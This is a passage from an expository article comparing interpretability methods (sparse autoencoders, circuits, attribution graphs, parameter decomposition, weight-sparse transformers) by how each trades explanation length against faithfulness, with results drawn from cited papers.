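He also claims that the complexity of a local explanation of a smooth function needs to grow only with the logarithm of the required precision. The proof divides the neighbourhood into small regions and approximates the function by a constant in each, but it does not count the information needed to store those constants. The claim cannot hold in general, because there are far more smooth functions than short programs.

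A third result concerns random yes-or-no functions of n binary inputs, which have the same form as a table of masked decisions. Rao claims that any explanation even slightly shorter than the table must get at least a quarter of the entries wrong, but his counting argument supports this only for explanations up to about 18 percent of the table's length, or roughly 180 bits for ten variables. Within that range, the argument confirms that some tables have no good short explanation. It is little evidence about trained networks, because their masked outputs are far from random.

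Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. That is a reasonable warning about explanations of entire models, but the theorem does not rule out an exact, readable answer if a regulator asks how one loan decision depended on ten stated factors. Whether such an answer exists depends on the network's 1,024 outputs for that applicant.

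## How do methods that explain a network's internals handle the same tradeoff?

Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network through its internal parts, such as neurons, weights and the numbers that pass from layer to layer. These explanations must also be accurate and short. But interactions describe the network as a whole, so researchers who study its parts need other tests. They have to decide what the parts must reproduce, how to count the parts, and what to do with whatever they fail to reproduce.

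### Sparse autoencoders

When a language model processes a token, each layer produces an activation, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each one stands for a single concept.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a vision network's activations, uses the standard training objective in its simplest form. The autoencoder minimises

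(mean squared difference between x and x̂) + λ · (mean of |z|),

where x is the activation, x̂ is its reconstruction, z is the list of feature strengths and λ sets the price of using features. The first term rewards a close match, and the second is the same kind of L1 penalty that Zhang's group uses to shorten a list of interactions. With 8,192 features, the reconstructions accounted for 99.78 percent of the variance in activations from new images.

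*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a loophole in the penalty. Doubling the length of a feature's direction while halving the feature's strength halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Researchers can prevent this by fixing every direction's length at 1. The penalty still makes the strengths too small, so researchers also report the average number of active features per activation, known as L0. A TopK autoencoder avoids the penalty by keeping only the k strongest features.

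A reconstruction can closely match an activation and still change the model's output substantially, because later layers may depend on whatever is missing. To test this, researchers put the reconstruction back into the model, run the remaining layers and measure the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a result for GPT-4. When the reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features replaced the activations of a single layer, the loss rose to the level that GPT-4 had reached after only 10 percent of its training computation.

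More recent methods have improved the tradeoff. *Aligned Training* (2026) tested a change to the training procedure on two small language models, Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. With the same number of active features, autoencoders trained this way matched the activations better and raised the model's loss less. Some of the remaining error may come from choosing the wrong features for a given input rather than from the dictionary. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) kept the dictionaries fixed but replaced the trained encoder with a slower search for the best features, which reduced the reconstruction error by 15 to 25 percent.

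A lower error can nevertheless go with worse features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained autoencoders on a toy network that squeezes 32 known features into activations of eight numbers. The network represents 22 of the features well, so the researchers could check how many of those 22 appeared in each dictionary:

| Autoencoder | Active features | Reconstruction error | True features recovered |
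|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |

The TopK autoencoder had about a tenth of the error of the other two but recovered the fewest true features, probably because 13 active features are too many for activations of only eight numbers. Nine suitable directions can produce any list of eight numbers, even if the autoencoder can only add them, so a close match is no evidence that the features are the right ones. The same is true of a full list of 2^n interactions. With about four active features, TopK recovered all 22 true features and the L1 version recovered 77 percent.

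Even a very short list may not be unique. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers activations that all lie along one direction, so the obvious explanation is a single line through the origin. The paper proves that infinitely many TopK autoencoders with k of at least 2 reconstruct these activations perfectly, and that two of these autoencoders can use features that are almost perpendicular to each other. Its construction tilts two features away from the true direction on opposite sides, so that their sideways parts cancel. If each tilts by 80 degrees, removing one of them produces a squared error about eight times as large as removing both. A researcher who removed features one at a time would conclude that both were extremely important, although neither points in a direction found in the data.

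### Circuits and what replaces the missing parts

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that is supposed to perform one task. In the classic example, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Their circuit has seven groups of attention heads, 26 in total. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that move information from one token to another.

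They judged the circuit by three criteria, which involve ablation, or replacing a part's value with one that carries no information about the input:

- Faithfulness means that the circuit performs the task about as well as the whole model when everything outside it is ablated.
- Completeness means that the circuit and the model still perform alike after researchers ablate the same heads in both, whichever of the circuit's heads they choose.
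- Minimality means that every head in the circuit matters, at least once certain other heads are gone.

Completeness tests can show that a circuit is missing backup parts. Suppose either of two heads can supply the name "Mary". A circuit with only one of them is faithful, but ablating that head stops the circuit from working, while the full model still works using the other head. Testing faithfulness alone would not reveal this OR relation. Completeness is similar to universal matching because it covers every subset of the circuit. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so researchers can test only some of them. Wang and colleagues found support for their circuit under all three criteria, but also gaps in the explanation.

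The scores depend heavily on what replaces an ablated part. The toy model v = x1 + 2·x2·x3 can serve as a network in which one part computes x1 and another computes 2·x2·x3. On the full input, the whole model outputs 3. A circuit that contains only the first part outputs 1 if zero replaces the second part's value, and 1.5 if the replacement is that part's average over the eight masked states, which is 0.5. If the replacement comes from another input with x2 and x3 visible, the circuit outputs 3 and gets a perfect score, even though it leaves out the larger part.

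*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that define an ablation, including the replacement value, the size of the parts and whether the ablation applies to all tokens or only some. No two of the earlier studies it compares made all six choices the same way, so their faithfulness scores are not directly comparable.

In experiments at OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) found that activation patching gave good scores much more easily than replacing values with their averages, but the circuits were less complete (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). Activation patching takes replacement values from a closely matched prompt. In one task, the model had to remember whether a variable held a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair used the same variable name, so patching could not detect the part of the circuit that copied the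 name. A stricter test, which replaces each irrelevant part with any value it takes on ordinary data, was much harder to pass than the one using averages.

Circuits may also fail on small variations of the task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used an automatic method to find circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2, keeping 5 percent of the connections. On the usual scale, 1 means a circuit performs as well as the whole model and 0 means it does no better than a fully ablated one. The circuit found on sentences with two people scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. A circuit found on a different version of the task scored 0.42 on the two-person sentences. At this size, the automatic method seems to have missed most of what the model does, even on the sentences used to find the circuit.

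*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) produced smaller circuits with the same faithfulness by letting a circuit include a connection at one position in the text and leave it out at others. These circuits have fewer parts partly because each part is more specific, just as the number of interactions in an explanation depends on the kinds of term it may use.

### An exact total with error terms

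*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method developed at Anthropic that exactly reproduces a language model's output on one prompt. The method starts with a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and predicts a layer's output from its input. The transcoder replaces the model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the layers that process each token separately. It is called "cross-layer" because each feature can contribute to the outputs of all later MLPs.

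The largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 11.5 percent. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7 percent. Small errors accumulate from layer to layer. When the 18-layer model's transcoder replaced all its MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard because Ameisen and colleagues excluded those on which the original model was more than 80 percent confident.

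To explain a particular prompt, the method adds an error term to each MLP's output, equal to the true output minus the transcoder's prediction. It also freezes the factors that rescale activations and the attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens the model draws information from. The replacement model then has the same activations and output as the original model on that prompt.

An error term makes the total exact for any transcoder, however inaccurate. If an MLP's true output is 10 and the transcoder predicts 8, the error term is 2. If it predicts 0, the error term is 10 and the total is just as exact. In the earlier loan example, labelling the missing −0.7 as "error" would make the listed contributions add up to the network's output of −0.2, but the applicant would still not know why the bank refused the loan.

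An attribution graph displays the result. Its nodes are tokens, active features, error terms and possible outputs, and its connections show how much each node contributes to later ones. Error nodes have no incoming connections, so nobody can trace them back to the prompt. They usually appear alongside informative features, but when Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request disguised with scrambled capital letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph therefore could not show how the model had recognised the request.

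Ameisen and colleagues therefore measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that they can trace all the way back to the prompt's tokens. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to important nodes comes from sources other than errors. (This is unrelated to completeness as a criterion for circuits.) On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.37 and 0.78. Both measures use absolute values, so positive and negative errors cannot cancel.

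A full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers also remove less influential nodes and count them as errors. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, the tradeoff looked like this:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The replacement model matches the original exactly in every row of the table because the pruning affects only what the reader sees. The table is more informative than the exact match because it shows what a reader loses with a shorter explanation.

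Freezing the attention patterns can hide even more than the error terms do. One prompt ends "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model predicts "Sally". The graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the interesting part, that the model attends to "Sally" because it follows "Aunt". Neither score counts this omission as an error, because the frozen pattern is part of the replacement model.

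A better test is to change a feature and see whether the replacement model and the original respond the same way. One layer after the change, the responses pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement), with a normalised error of about 0.4. The disagreement grew considerably over later layers. The graphs were better at ranking which features affect which others, with a correlation of 0.72 between predicted and measured effects. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat the graphs as hypotheses to test.

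### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, into components that each perform a small part of its computation. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) set three requirements in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. The components must add up to the original weights (faithfulness), the network should need as few of them as possible on each input (minimality), and each one should be as simple as possible (simplicity).

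This kind of faithfulness is stricter than output match, since networks with different weights can behave identically. But it is also easy to satisfy, because a single component equal to the whole network meets it. The choice of components therefore depends mostly on the other two requirements. Braun and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, but every component took as much memory as the network it came from.

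*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses much smaller pieces. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices, each the product of one column and one row of numbers. A 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 entries, but a rank-one matrix of that size can be described with only 1,536 numbers. A small network estimates how important each piece is for each input, on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, the method weakens the unimportant pieces by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same.

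The amounts are random because pieces can cancel each other, just as omitted interactions can. If one piece adds 100 to an output and another subtracts 100, a test that removed all the unimportant pieces at once could class both as unimportant, even though removing only one would change the output by 100. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) therefore require the output to stay the same when any subset of the unimportant pieces is removed. This is the nearest internal counterpart to matching on all masked states, and it has the same difficulty, since there are far too many subsets to check. Their method samples subsets at random and also searches for the worst cases.

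They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the first full language model to be decomposed in this way. An extra term for each matrix absorbs any difference from the original weights, so the sum is exact by construction. Of 9,972 pieces in use, the model needed an average of 205 at each position in a text. The table shows its loss without the extra terms:

| Pieces kept | Loss | Training computation recovered |
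|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important pieces, with the others weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss. This measure makes small differences in loss look much larger, which is reasonable because the last improvements in a language model take the most computation. The sparse explanation with about 205 pieces, which corresponds to the fourth row, performs like the original model after an eighth of its training, so the omitted pieces evidently matter, at least in combination.

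The decomposition failed more seriously when Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the worst case. They measured the gap between the outputs of the original and ablated models by their KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination of unimportant pieces, the divergence was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25.3. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would score at most 10.8. The decomposition is therefore far from matching the original model on every subset. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches might not be desirable, but they also describe the decomposition as "clearly not at all robust" to a search of that length.

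They also compared their pieces with transcoder features in the model's MLPs. For a given number of active parts, their method raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder, partly because they had trained it to match the final output, while the transcoders had been trained to match each layer. When all the methods were trained on the same objectives, their method no longer had a clear lead, although it still did better when the test differed from the training objective.

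### Building simplicity into the network

Gao and colleagues instead trained networks that are easier to explain. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

They tested the models on 20 small Python tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15 when everything outside it was replaced with average values. That loss corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

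Some circuits are short enough to follow completely. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this analysis to single weights and finds that many of them in weight-sparse models have a recognisable function, unlike the weights of dense models.

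Here, making the explanation simpler mostly harms the network rather than the explanation. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed model size, sparser weights produced smaller circuits but higher loss. Larger models improved both circuit size and loss, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

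These explanations also contain some error. Besides allowing a loss of 0.15, Gao and colleagues rescale and shift each circuit's final output to correct its confidence, and say they are unsure whether this is justified in general. Zhang and colleagues make a similar correction to a shortened list of interactions by adding a constant.

A weight-sparse model is also not the model most people want to understand, so the researchers trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. In one test, they changed the sparse model's record of an opening quotation mark from double to single and passed the change across the bridge to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. This is promising, but they describe the results as preliminary, and the dense model had only four layers.

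### Testing inputs and testing parts

These methods differ most in which changes to the input or the network an explanation has to survive:

| Method | What the explanation must reproduce | Changes it must survive | Where the error goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND-OR interactions | Output on one input | Every combination of masked variables | A tolerance and the discarded interactions |
| Sparse autoencoders | Activations across a dataset | None in training | The unreconstructed part of each activation |
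| Circuits | Performance on a task | Ablating everything outside the circuit | The gap in performance |
| Attribution graphs | Activations and output on one prompt | None for the exact match | Error nodes |
| Parameter decomposition | The weights, and outputs across a dataset | Ablating unimportant pieces | The extra terms and a higher loss |
| Weight-sparse networks | Performance on a task | Ablating everything outside the circuit | The allowed loss and the network's lower ability |

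Universal matching is the only one of these standards that researchers check on every case it covers, which they can do because they limit an input to about ten variables. It is also the only one that requires a correct prediction after important parts are removed. Parameter decomposition requires the output to stay the same when unimportant parts are removed, but provides no prediction for when important ones are. The completeness criterion for circuits comes closer to requiring one, because the circuit and the model must deteriorate together.

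A simple mechanism can produce a long list of interactions, so a match on masked inputs does not show how much work the network does. Suppose the earlier network that counts visible variables had ten variables and output 1 when at least five were visible. An explanation made only of AND interactions would need 638 of them, and one made only of OR interactions would need 386. The network could do the same calculation with one neuron that adds up its inputs and another that applies the threshold. Gao and colleagues found a similar mechanism in a model that determines how many brackets to close at the end of a Python list. One attention head averages a signal from the opening brackets, and a second head applies a threshold.

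Knowing the mechanism also allows predictions about inputs that are not masked versions of the original. Because the bracket circuit takes an average over the whole text, Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. Interactions extracted from a short list would have given no reason to expect this, even if they matched the model's output on every masked version of that list.

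Conversely, an exact account of the internals can miss how the output depends on the input. The attribution graph for "Aunt Sally" reproduces the model's output perfectly but leaves out the role of the first "Aunt". Masking that word would probably make "Sally" less likely, and an extraction that included both words as variables should find a joint effect. From that effect, the researchers could learn that the graph was missing something, but not which attention heads were responsible.

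Explanations of a network's weights have the same limitation. Even if a list of components adds up exactly to the weights, someone still has to run the network or work through the calculation to find out what it will output for a given sentence.

OpenAI released its weight-sparse models together with their circuits, so researchers could now apply both kinds of test to the same network. In the string-closing task, the type of the opening quotation mark should strongly affect which of the two closing marks the model predicts, and the other tokens should have little effect. Large effects among unrelated tokens in the extracted interactions would probably reflect the masking or the choice of split between AND and OR. The bracket task would be a harder test because its known mechanism is short but its list of interactions may be long.
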